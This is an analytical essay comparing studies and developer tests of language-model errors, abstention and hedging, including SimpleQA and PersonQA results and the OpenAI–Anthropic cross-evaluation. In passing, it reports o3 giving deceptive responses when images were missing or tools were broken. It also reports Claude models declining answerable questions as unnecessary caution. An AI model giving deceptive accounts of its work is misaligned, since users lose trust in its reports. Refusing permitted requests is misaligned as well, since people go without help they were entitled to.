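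If success falls along a logistic curve, the underlying metric equals the curve's steepest slope. The researchers convert this slope *x* to a score out of 100 with the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 1), so a slope of 1 scores 50, a slope of 4 scores 80, and a vertical drop scores 100.

The shaped-up models were less concordant than the raw ones. When the researchers counted both avoidance and correct answers as success, the shaped-up models were not much more concordant than the raw ones. Concordance can fall even when a model gets better at easy questions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% on easy questions and from 5% to 45% on hard ones, the gap between them shrinks from 65 points to 30. Kaltenbrunner's summary does not account for this. On easy questions, Zhou and colleagues mostly describe a lack of progress.

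### The long sum and the short one

The study gives the example of a model that adds 50-digit numbers but fails "Add 3913 and 92". The short sum has two carries, one from the tens and one from the hundreds, so it scores 50 on the scale. A sum of two random 50-digit numbers has about 25 carries and scores over 99.9. If the model behaved like Q, a correct answer to the long sum would guarantee a correct answer to the short one, and a user who had seen it add 50-digit numbers would be right to stop checking. That inference fails for a model like P.

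The example also partly reflects wording, since the model may get "3913 + 92 =" right, and that prompt has the same two carries and the same difficulty score. Each point on the study's difficulty curves averages 15 wordings, so a question the model gets wrong under three of them adds errors to its bin even if the model usually solves it. The researchers also checked whether particular wordings would produce an error-free range, but the variation described above also affected easy questions.

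Anagrams are a better illustration than addition, because the GPT models' errors on easy questions were more obvious there. The published anagram scores fit a curve of the same kind. o1-preview missed "yummy", which scores about 32 on that curve, but solved "electroluminescence", which scores about 99. Llama 3.1 405B also missed "yummy" in the same collection of examples by Zhou and colleagues.

### What people infer from one answer

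*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people guess what else a model can do after seeing it answer one question. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a certain question right, then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, 57 in academic and professional subjects and 22 chosen to be hard for language models. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so in later rounds the researchers chose more pairs that were likely to.

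People revised their estimates predictably. The researchers trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and tested it on 492 new pairs. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for a method that knew only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. In one example, seeing a model fail a basic question about colour lowered expectations for a complex chemistry question, while seeing it pass the basic question changed little. These people were treating the model as if, like model Q, it had a limit on how difficult a question it could answer.

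Vafa and colleagues then asked how well such expectations fit eight real models. Let *y* be 1 if the model gets a question right and 0 if not, and let *b* be the probability of success that people would expect, as estimated by BERT. Each question scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the weight on errors. A user with α = 1 relies on the model whenever a right answer seems more than 50% likely. With α = 99 the threshold is 99%. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 random pairs of questions and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. Higher is better.

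| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

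I would take the last row's finding about overtrust seriously, but its ranking of the models much less so, because the best and worst scores are only 0.013 apart, on 500 pairs. At this threshold nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, and the rescaling removes any credit for getting fewer of them wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. People would trust both models far too much on the questions they fail, even though GPT-4 fails fewer.

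Their theoretical point holds up better. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and asks it ten questions of each kind, ten of its thirty answers are wrong. The second model can answer everything the first can, yet it gives this user more errors. The researchers prove that for any two such models, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong, there is some pattern of use under which the weaker one performs better. The proof shows only that such a pattern exists, not how often real users follow it.

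### Later comparisons on the same questions

Several later studies gave the same questions to people and to models, and on average the models still made more errors on questions that people found harder. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three people missed, 25.5% of those that one person solved, 36.8% of those that two solved and 46.8% of those that all three solved. Smaller models showed a weaker pattern or none. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its maximum setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single reason for the model's success, except that it seemed better at producing and judging candidate answers. Three misses are a loose standard for difficulty, though, because a puzzle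 that half the population can solve has a one-in-eight chance of being missed by all three people.

Models also do worse on French trivia as the questions get harder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), their average accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on the middle level and 48% on expert questions. The researchers then gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which models scored highest and the six on which they scored lowest. People did steadily worse from beginner to expert in both sets of topics. On the models' worst topics, the models stayed close to random guessing at every level, and people outscored them. The researchers suspect that a model's accuracy depends on how much its training data contains about the topic. Five people is a small sample, and choosing the models' worst topics guarantees low scores there. Still, the result suggests that models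 are likely to make errors on easy questions about topics that are familiar to most people in a place but rare in training data.

Individual questions can depart from the average trend, with models missing some that most people get right and answering some that people miss. In a Japanese quiz question from *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answer "lantern", while GPT-4o often answers "torch". *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4V, an older model that takes images as well as text, got some questions right that all three human testers had missed, especially in business and medicine, and sometimes failed easier ones.

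On some tasks, models and people even make the same mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changes a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect so that the right answer changes, and finds that people and models make similar errors after the change. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the responses of gemma-4-12b, a small open model, matched those of individual participants as closely as participants matched one another. People's accuracy on these problems was fairly low, so the study provides little evidence about questions that people find easy.

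Differences in model strength may explain why these findings vary. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on seven kinds of sentence that psychologists know are hard to understand, alongside simpler versions. Models' errors looked most like people's when the models were neither too weak nor too strong. A weak model fails both versions and a strong one passes both, so their scores don't show which sentences people find harder. This fits the Dutch puzzles, where the smallest models scored below 14% at every level. The pattern also implies that a weaker link with human difficulty can mean that a model has improved. Garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to an interpretation that later words overturn, were an exception because even the stronger models had trouble with them, as people do.

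Some apparent conflicts come from different meanings of "difficult". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a combined analysis of studies in which language models grade students' short answers, found that agreement among human graders did not predict how well models agreed with them, and warns against assuming that what is hard for people is hard for models. But it measures difficulty by disagreement between graders, which often reflects an ambiguous question or marking scheme and is weak evidence of whether people expect to fail the question.

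### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty score does not show whether a question is hard because it involves a long sum or an obscure city. Several of the *Nature* researchers have since replaced it with separate ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each question on how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same method to choose small test sets, describes 18 scoring guides, each of which GPT-4o uses to rate questions from 0 to 5. The guides cover logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and "calibrating knowns and unknowns", among others. The last is close to the ability a model needs to abstain sensibly.

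A question about the surroundings of Akil might rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning, while a long sum would rate low on knowledge and high on reasoning. The researchers combine these ratings with a model's past results to build a profile of its abilities. They also train a separate program, an "assessor", to predict whether the model will get a new question right. Two questions with the same human difficulty score could then have quite different forecasts for the same model. Earlier methods predicted a model's average score on a whole test, whereas the assessors predict its success on individual new questions.

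This addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 study, since a company could use such forecasts to decide which requests to pass to a model. It helps ordinary users less, because they have no assessor and rely on their own sense of what is hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that any list of abilities reflects the culture that produced it.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that comparisons with "human level" are misleading when the human sample is narrow. They propose scales in which each level represents a probability of success across the world's population. The 2024 scale relied on paid online volunteers' guesses about an "average human", so a better-defined population would help with oddities such as the 23 for a sum without carries.

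### Whether easy questions have become safe

Models make fewer errors on easy questions than they did in 2023, but there is no good evidence of a difficulty range in which they make none. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of the gap between what people and models find difficult that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". Universitat Politècnica de València quoted him in its press release and said that it had not. Newer models do better on hard questions, as the Dutch puzzles show, but that doesn't show how they do on easy ones. Even after removing faulty questions, Vendrow and colleagues found that the leading models of early 2025 still made errors on primary-school word problems.

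Kim, Gu and colleagues examined how such failures are distributed by varying the details of primary-school word problems and running them on three capable but not top-of-the-range models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). On some problems the failures were systematic rather than random. By concentrating on the variants that were prone to fail, the researchers could estimate reliability with up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing needs. Systematic failures are easier for a developer to find and repair, but not easier for a user to foresee, because changing the numbers in a school problem hardly changes how difficult it looks.

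Kim and colleagues also point out that a score of 99.9% means 1,000 failures in every million questions. Small tests can't rule out much higher failure rates. If a model got all of the roughly 24 transformations in the study's easiest bin right, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, that limit falls to about 0.3%. A few errors are enough to show that an easy range is unsafe, but showing that one is as reliable as people expect a calculator to be would take hundreds of thousands of questions.

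## Do people notice the wrong answers?

A wrong answer does less harm when the reader can tell it is wrong. In their second survey, S2, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can recognize wrong answers. They showed participants a model's output and asked them to mark it as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to choose "unsure". The participants were paid volunteers recruited through Prolific, an online research service, and most were not experts in the subjects they judged.

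Accepting a wrong answer as correct is the dangerous mistake when people judge a model's output. Rejecting a correct answer wastes time, and mistaking an evasive reply for a wrong answer does almost no harm. Zhou and colleagues found very few difficulty ranges, in any of the five tasks, where people accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the researchers to call the model safe to use. People accepted wrong answers even though they could have chosen "unsure". IBM concluded in its article on the study that people are poorly equipped to supervise these models reliably.

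### How often people accepted wrong answers

The best-known figure for S2 comes from the press. In the Futurism article *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*, Landymore wrote that participants misjudged the accuracy of the chatbots' answers between 10 and 40 percent of the time. That wording could include rejecting correct answers, but in *Nature*'s news story, which the article draws on, the range is how often people classified inaccurate answers as accurate. The range is best treated as a rough press figure because it doesn't appear in the main text of the *Nature* paper, which plots the results for each task against difficulty but gives no number of participants and no acceptance rate for any task.

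Even an exact percentage would need a clear denominator. Zhou and colleagues describe the frequency of non-avoidant cases in which people believe a wrong output is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and people accept 15 of the wrong answers. They are misled on 15% of all the answers but miss 75% of the errors. With a very accurate model, the first figure could be close to zero even if people still missed 75% of the errors.

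Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on hard questions, but people did not reject more answers. People could recognize that a question was hard but still often accepted a wrong answer to it. The researchers had expected easy questions to be the safest, because models should make fewer errors on them and people should be better at catching those errors. That held only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams.

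Accepting an answer one can't check can be reasonable. If a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, a person who knows nothing about the subject will do best by marking every answer correct, even though they will miss every error. This policy does badly on hard questions, where the model is wrong more often than not, so the results for those questions are stronger evidence of overreliance than the results for easy ones. "Unsure" would have been the sensible choice on hard questions, although participants on a flat hourly rate had less reason to be careful than a patient reading about their own medicine.

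### Why sums and anagrams were safer

Zhou and colleagues explain the two exceptions by how easy the answers are to check. Checking an anagram of any length only requires comparing letters, which fits the wider safe range for anagrams. Most people have to redo a sum to check it, which takes a few seconds for 24427 + 7120. It takes much longer for two numbers of more than 20 digits, and they may make a mistake themselves.

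City questions offer no quick check, and neither does graduate-level chemistry for anyone who isn't a chemist.

The transformations are the most worrying case, because readers can miss errors even though the prompt often contains everything needed to check the output. In the task about a patient's medicines, a reader can compare the model's list with the record line by line, but having the record doesn't help much if checking means reading all of it closely. The most likely mistake is to include a drug that the record mentions only because the patient reacted badly to it, and a reader can't spot that from the alphabetical list alone. S2 found no safe range for these tasks.

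A study of programmers suggests that relevant skills may help people notice wrong answers but are not enough. Researchers at Purdue University gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. According to Quartz, 52% of its answers contained incorrect information, and participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They also preferred ChatGPT's answers in 35% of cases because the answers were comprehensive and well written. The 39% can't be compared directly with S2, since a long programming answer can be partly right, but it makes participants' lack of expertise less likely to be the whole explanation for S2's results.

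S2 is also limited by its age, since its outputs came from models of 2023 or earlier. Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out this weakness of the whole study when it appeared. Newer models make fewer errors, so people have fewer wrong answers to accept. But the remaining errors may be the hardest to check, such as those about obscure facts, so the share that people miss could stay the same or rise.

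### Whether the wording gives a wrong answer away

Readers who can't check an answer can still look at how the model words it. "I think it was 1912" should be a warning if models say "I think" mainly when they are likely to be wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* on five models that anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

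The researchers took 142 factual questions from existing tests of trivia, geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions. They put each question to every model twice, once in full and once without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then marked each answer as right or wrong and graded its wording as hedged (phrases such as "I think" and "might"), qualified (words such as "likely" and "generally", as well as any plain statement) or assertive (words such as "definitely").

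Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Almost all of these were plain or mildly qualified statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers were assertive. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates how assertive the wrong answers were, though a plain tone gives readers no reason to doubt a false statement.

The paper's percentages imply the following counts for the 1,169 answers that the models attempted.

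| Wording | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were wrong much more often than the others. But models hedged only 200 answers, and the absence of a hedge gave the reader very little information. A user who threw out every hedged answer would lose 72 correct ones and still have 390 wrong ones. The error rate among the remaining answers would be 40.2%, compared with 44.3% among all answers.

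Sadi and colleagues summarize this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more uncertain wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, and in about 8% only the right one does. In the other 70%, both answers have a hedge or neither does. Hedging alone therefore scores 0.57 (22% plus half of 70%). The researchers' three-level grading scored 0.56, so separating assertive answers from the rest did not help.

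Questions with a missing detail are a harder test because the model has to guess what the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail in only 27 of 471 answers. A user who forgot to name the chief would usually get either a clarifying question or the name of a tribe, with no sign that the model had assumed a particular chief.

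The exact percentages depend on how the researchers ran the study and graded the wording:

- Every prompt came with an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model that follows it may leave out hedges it would otherwise include.
- The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and tested no closed commercial models.
- Because "likely" counted as unhedged, some of the 75.3% did carry a mild warning.
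- The two raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first. They reread their definitions and graded it again, and then agreed on every answer they had both graded, so the line between "hedged" and "qualified" may not be obvious to other people.

The raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later reclassified 247 such replies and refusals as abstentions, which probably made the result more trustworthy. Many of these replies presumably included phrases such as "I'm not sure which team you mean", so counting them as errors would have made hedging look like a better warning of a wrong answer than it is.

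The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Google's older Gemma 3 27B, at 80.9%, hedged its errors much less often than Gemma 4 31B, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### How people respond to hedges, explanations and sources

People pay attention to hedges when they see them. In an experiment by UC Irvine's Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people read a model's answers with explanations (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure the answer is A" when it was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was medium and "I am sure" when it was high. Participants had significantly less confidence in the low-confidence answers than in the medium ones, and the difference between medium and high followed a similar pattern.

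The experiment shows that a well-timed hedge can work. In ordinary use, models choose their own words, and Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research that found only moderate agreement between those words and a model's internal uncertainty. A reader who responds to wording as the participants did would trust the unhedged answers most, and in *Wrong with Confidence* 40% of those were wrong.

Participants in the UC Irvine experiment were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The length of an answer can depend on things unrelated to its accuracy. When Sadi and colleagues put medical questions to their five models, the answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user and about 260 to 270 words for one who claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The researchers did not measure whether the longer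 answers were better. If they weren't, users who state a role could trust the answers more without good reason.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared several features of a response, first by watching people think aloud as they answered factual questions with ChatGPT, then in a preregistered controlled experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so explanations didn't help them tell good answers from bad ones.

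Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included a source they could consult, or when its explanation contradicted itself, which they took as a sign that the model was unreliable. Developers can't make much use of contradictions, because a model that reasons more carefully will produce fewer of them and can still be wrong. Sources are more promising because they let readers check a factual answer without solving the problem again, somewhat as they can already check the solution to an anagram. But sources help only readers who open them, and only if they contain the relevant fact.

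People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that people might stop checking AI if it becomes accurate often enough. Suppose a model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and its user checks three quarters of the answers and catches every error among them. The user then accepts about 5 wrong answers. If a better model gets 10 wrong but the user checks just a quarter of its answers, the user accepts 7 or 8 wrong answers.

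## Developers' own tests of successive models, 2024 to 2026

The *Nature* study covered models only up to 2023. For later models, much of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a "system card" with each major release, which describes the model and the safety tests they ran on it. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI also published results on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PersonQA, in enough detail to separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

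### How SimpleQA and PersonQA work

SimpleQA asks for single facts that few people know, such as the name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 or the US TV station that first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. The "simple" in its name refers to the grading. Human annotators wrote each question to have one answer that should never change and was available by the end of 2023. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first one's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of these. From the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because two reputable websites give different dates.

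The annotators also read four responses to each question from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one response was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore a collection of questions that GPT-4 tended to miss, so a 50% error rate on it doesn't mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are wrong. The selection could also make OpenAI's later models look worse than a competitor's, because models from one company may get the same questions wrong. Wei and colleagues tested Claude models partly to check this, and found that they had trouble with the questions too.

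A ChatGPT model with written grading instructions compares each response with the reference answer. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. Outsiders cannot check the PersonQA results by rerunning the test, as they can with SimpleQA, whose questions OpenAI published.

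OpenAI mostly turns off web search in its published SimpleQA comparisons. With search on, the test is almost trivial for current models. The results therefore show how models perform when they have to rely on what they learned in training, which is when abstention matters most.

### The figures side by side

The table below combines four reports. Wei and colleagues published the November 2024 figures. The April 2025 figures on both tests come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and those for August come from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The October figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares two dated versions of GPT-5. All numbers are percentages.

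| Test and date of report | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 79 |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 77 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 61 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 56 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 91 |
| | GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 61 |
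| | o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 89 |
| | o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 53 |
| SimpleQA, Apr 2025 | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| SimpleQA, Aug 2025 | GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 | 54 |
| | gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | 51 |
| | o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| | gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |
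| | gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74 |
| SimpleQA, Oct 2025 | GPT-5, 15 August version | 46 | 49 | 5 | 52 |
| | GPT-5, 3 October version | 44 | 52 | 4 | 54 |
| PersonQA, Apr 2025 | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |

OpenAI's system cards give only the correct and wrong shares, so the abstention rates from April 2025 onward are 100% minus those two shares. A table by Kalai and colleagues confirms this calculation for two of the models, listing abstention rates of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. For PersonQA, the remainder could include responses that the grader put in another category.

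Rows with the same test and date come from the same table, so they very probably share a prompt and settings. OpenAI states that the November 2024 and August 2025 runs had no web access. The April and October 2025 runs probably had none either, since their scores are near 50% and models with search get almost everything right.

Rows with different dates are much harder to compare, even on the same questions. GPT-4o got 38% right in November 2024 and 44% in August 2025, and o3 went from 49% to 54% between April and August 2025. With 4,326 questions, chance would rarely move a score more than about 1.5 points from its true value, so the shifts must have come from something else, such as an updated model, a different prompt or a different grader. OpenAI notes in its cards that comparison figures come from the latest versions of its models and may differ from those at launch. A five-point gap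 between two models in different reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### From GPT-4o to o3

In the first run, GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and got most of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right but abstained on 35%. Wei and colleagues summarize each model with an F-score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over the questions it attempted. GPT-4o has a slightly higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a much higher net score, −7 to −23. So even on identical questions, the ranking of two models depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized.

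GPT-4o seldom declined to answer, although its outputs gave some indication of which answers were likely to be right. Wei and colleagues asked the models for a best guess with a percentage confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, though every model overstated its confidence. They also asked the models each question 100 times, and the answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right. A developer could have used either signal to make GPT-4o decline some questions.

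The o1 reasoning models abstained more than the GPT-4o models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggested that o1-mini and o1-preview might be using their reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer. But o3 and o4-mini also reason before they answer, and on SimpleQA o3 answered every question and o4-mini answered 99%. Reasoning may make abstention possible, but whether a model abstains seems to depend on the rest of its training.

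The change was larger on PersonQA. Between o1 and o3, correct answers rose from 47% to 59% and wrong answers from 16% to 33%. OpenAI wrote in the system card that o3 makes "more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, and that the cause needed more research. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because answering more questions with the same skill would not have raised the error rate per attempt, which went from 25% to 36%. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, which produced 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones.

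Willison found the doubling interesting but was unsure whether it justified dozens of headlines about o3 and o4-mini hallucinating far more than earlier models. The headlines fit the PersonQA results, where o3 made more errors than o1, both in total and per attempt. They fit the SimpleQA results less well. Wrong answers there rose from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3, but errors per attempt rose only from 48% to 51%.

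OpenAI later suggested that its models do badly without browsing because it optimized them on the assumption that they could browse. That could explain o3's results, since OpenAI built o3 to search the web while it reasons, and a model that can look things up has little need to decline. But GPT-5 can browse too, and one of its versions abstained on more than half of SimpleQA with browsing off, so access to a search tool doesn't force a model to guess without one.

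### The GPT-5 models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models in one product. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answers harder ones. Both have smaller versions. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking to o3, and gpt-5-thinking-mini to o4-mini.

The small reasoning model changed most. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 24 right answers and 75 wrong ones, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones and declined the other 52. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini still scores higher on accuracy. gpt-5-thinking-mini still isn't a good source of obscure facts, since 54% of the answers it gives are wrong.

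The large reasoning model changed much less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking got about the same share of questions right and gave 6 fewer wrong answers per 100. It abstained on 5 per 100. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Across all of SimpleQA, the larger model gave more than twice as many right answers as the mini model and about 50% more wrong ones.

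This resembles the 2024 finding that more capable models answer more of the questions they can't get right. But that finding has limits, because o4-mini was less capable than o3 and guessed just as readily. OpenAI's small models almost never abstained in one generation and abstained more than half the time in the next. A small model stores fewer facts and so should abstain more often, but how the developer trains it determines whether it does.

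Wrong answers were at 47% for gpt-5-main and 52% for GPT-4o, a gap no larger than the shifts that the same model showed between reports. In OpenAI's October addendum, GPT-5's wrong answers rose from 49% in the August version to 52% in the October version, and its abstentions fell from about 5% to 4%. The addendum was about sensitive conversations, so this change may be a side effect of training for something else, or may not matter.

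OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not do something by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for saying so. The effect on similar tests was large. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive response 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. When a browsing tool was broken, the rates were 11% and 61%. On *AbstentionBench*, the test built from unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

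Those gains are much larger than the one on SimpleQA. One plausible reason is that the conversation contains evidence of a missing image or a failed tool, whereas a model that lacks a fact has to judge whether the name it produces is remembered from training or guessed. Training a model to report missing images and failed tools may do little to help it recognize when it doesn't know a fact.

OpenAI based its headline claims about GPT-5 on other tests. It used an automated grader with web search to check responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on for the models. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained a major factual error 78% less often than those from o3. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking gave 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and o3 gave 46, a 13% reduction. Both figures can be right, because the ChatGPT prompts call for longer answers and allow the model to look things up. The 78%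 figure is more relevant to someone using ChatGPT with search, while the 13% figure is closer to what the *Nature* study measured.

The larger number relies on an automated grader, which is a weak point. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader was usually right and had found errors the people missed, but no outside group took part in that judgment.

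### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on two sets of factual questions, with browsing and other tools turned off.

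One of them, the Person Hallucinations Test, is similar in subject to PersonQA. OpenAI generated its prompts by inserting names from Wikidata, an open database, into templates, such as a request for a short biography or for a date to put in an encyclopedia entry. The facts tested include birth dates, spouses and doctoral advisers. A response with even one wrong detail counts as an error, so a model that writes a full biography takes a much greater risk than one that declines.

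The other set was SimpleQA. The two Claude models behaved similarly on both sets, declining as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered nearly every SimpleQA question. On the person test, o3 and o4-mini declined just over a tenth as often as the Claude models and gave more wrong answers, but o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, had the best results of all six models on this test, and GPT-4.1 also did better than o3 and o4-mini.

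On SimpleQA, o3 gave about as many correct answers as wrong ones, and the ratio was similar for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's breakdown by topic, Opus 4's refusal rate ranged from 33% on history to 62% on music, so its overall rate lies between the two. If half of its answers were wrong, it gave between 19 and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. The corresponding estimate for o3 is 46 to 51. Sonnet 4 declined between 33% and 81% of questions depending on the topic, which gives an estimate of about 10 to 34.

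A user who asked every question would therefore have received far fewer errors from Claude than from o3, but the answers Claude did give were no more reliable. This is a little surprising, because a model that declines its hardest questions should be more accurate on the rest. Perhaps the Claude models knew fewer of these facts than o3 and declined sensibly, or knew about as many and declined the wrong questions. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by also telling the Claude models to answer every question, but its report describes no such run.

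Individual examples show that Claude declined some questions unnecessarily. Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information when asked for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, while o3 correctly described her as a 19th-century American sculptor known for her busts of Abraham Lincoln. But in an example from OpenAI, o3 wrongly accepted the premise of a question about how certain "allegations" had affected the career of the poet and printer Asa Benveniste. It answered that the allegations could not have hurt him because he had died in 1990. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and both Claude models declined.

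Some of the refusals had reasons other than ignorance. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to say where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married, while Opus 4 named the palace and the grader marked it correct. Sonnet 4's reply is ethical avoidance in the *Nature* study's terms, but the SimpleQA grader puts all refusals in a single category. The grader also marked Opus 4 correct for replying that the second video ever uploaded to YouTube is difficult to identify, although SimpleQA's rules require the specific title. The Claude figures therefore include some refusals unrelated to knowledge and perhaps miss some real abstentions.

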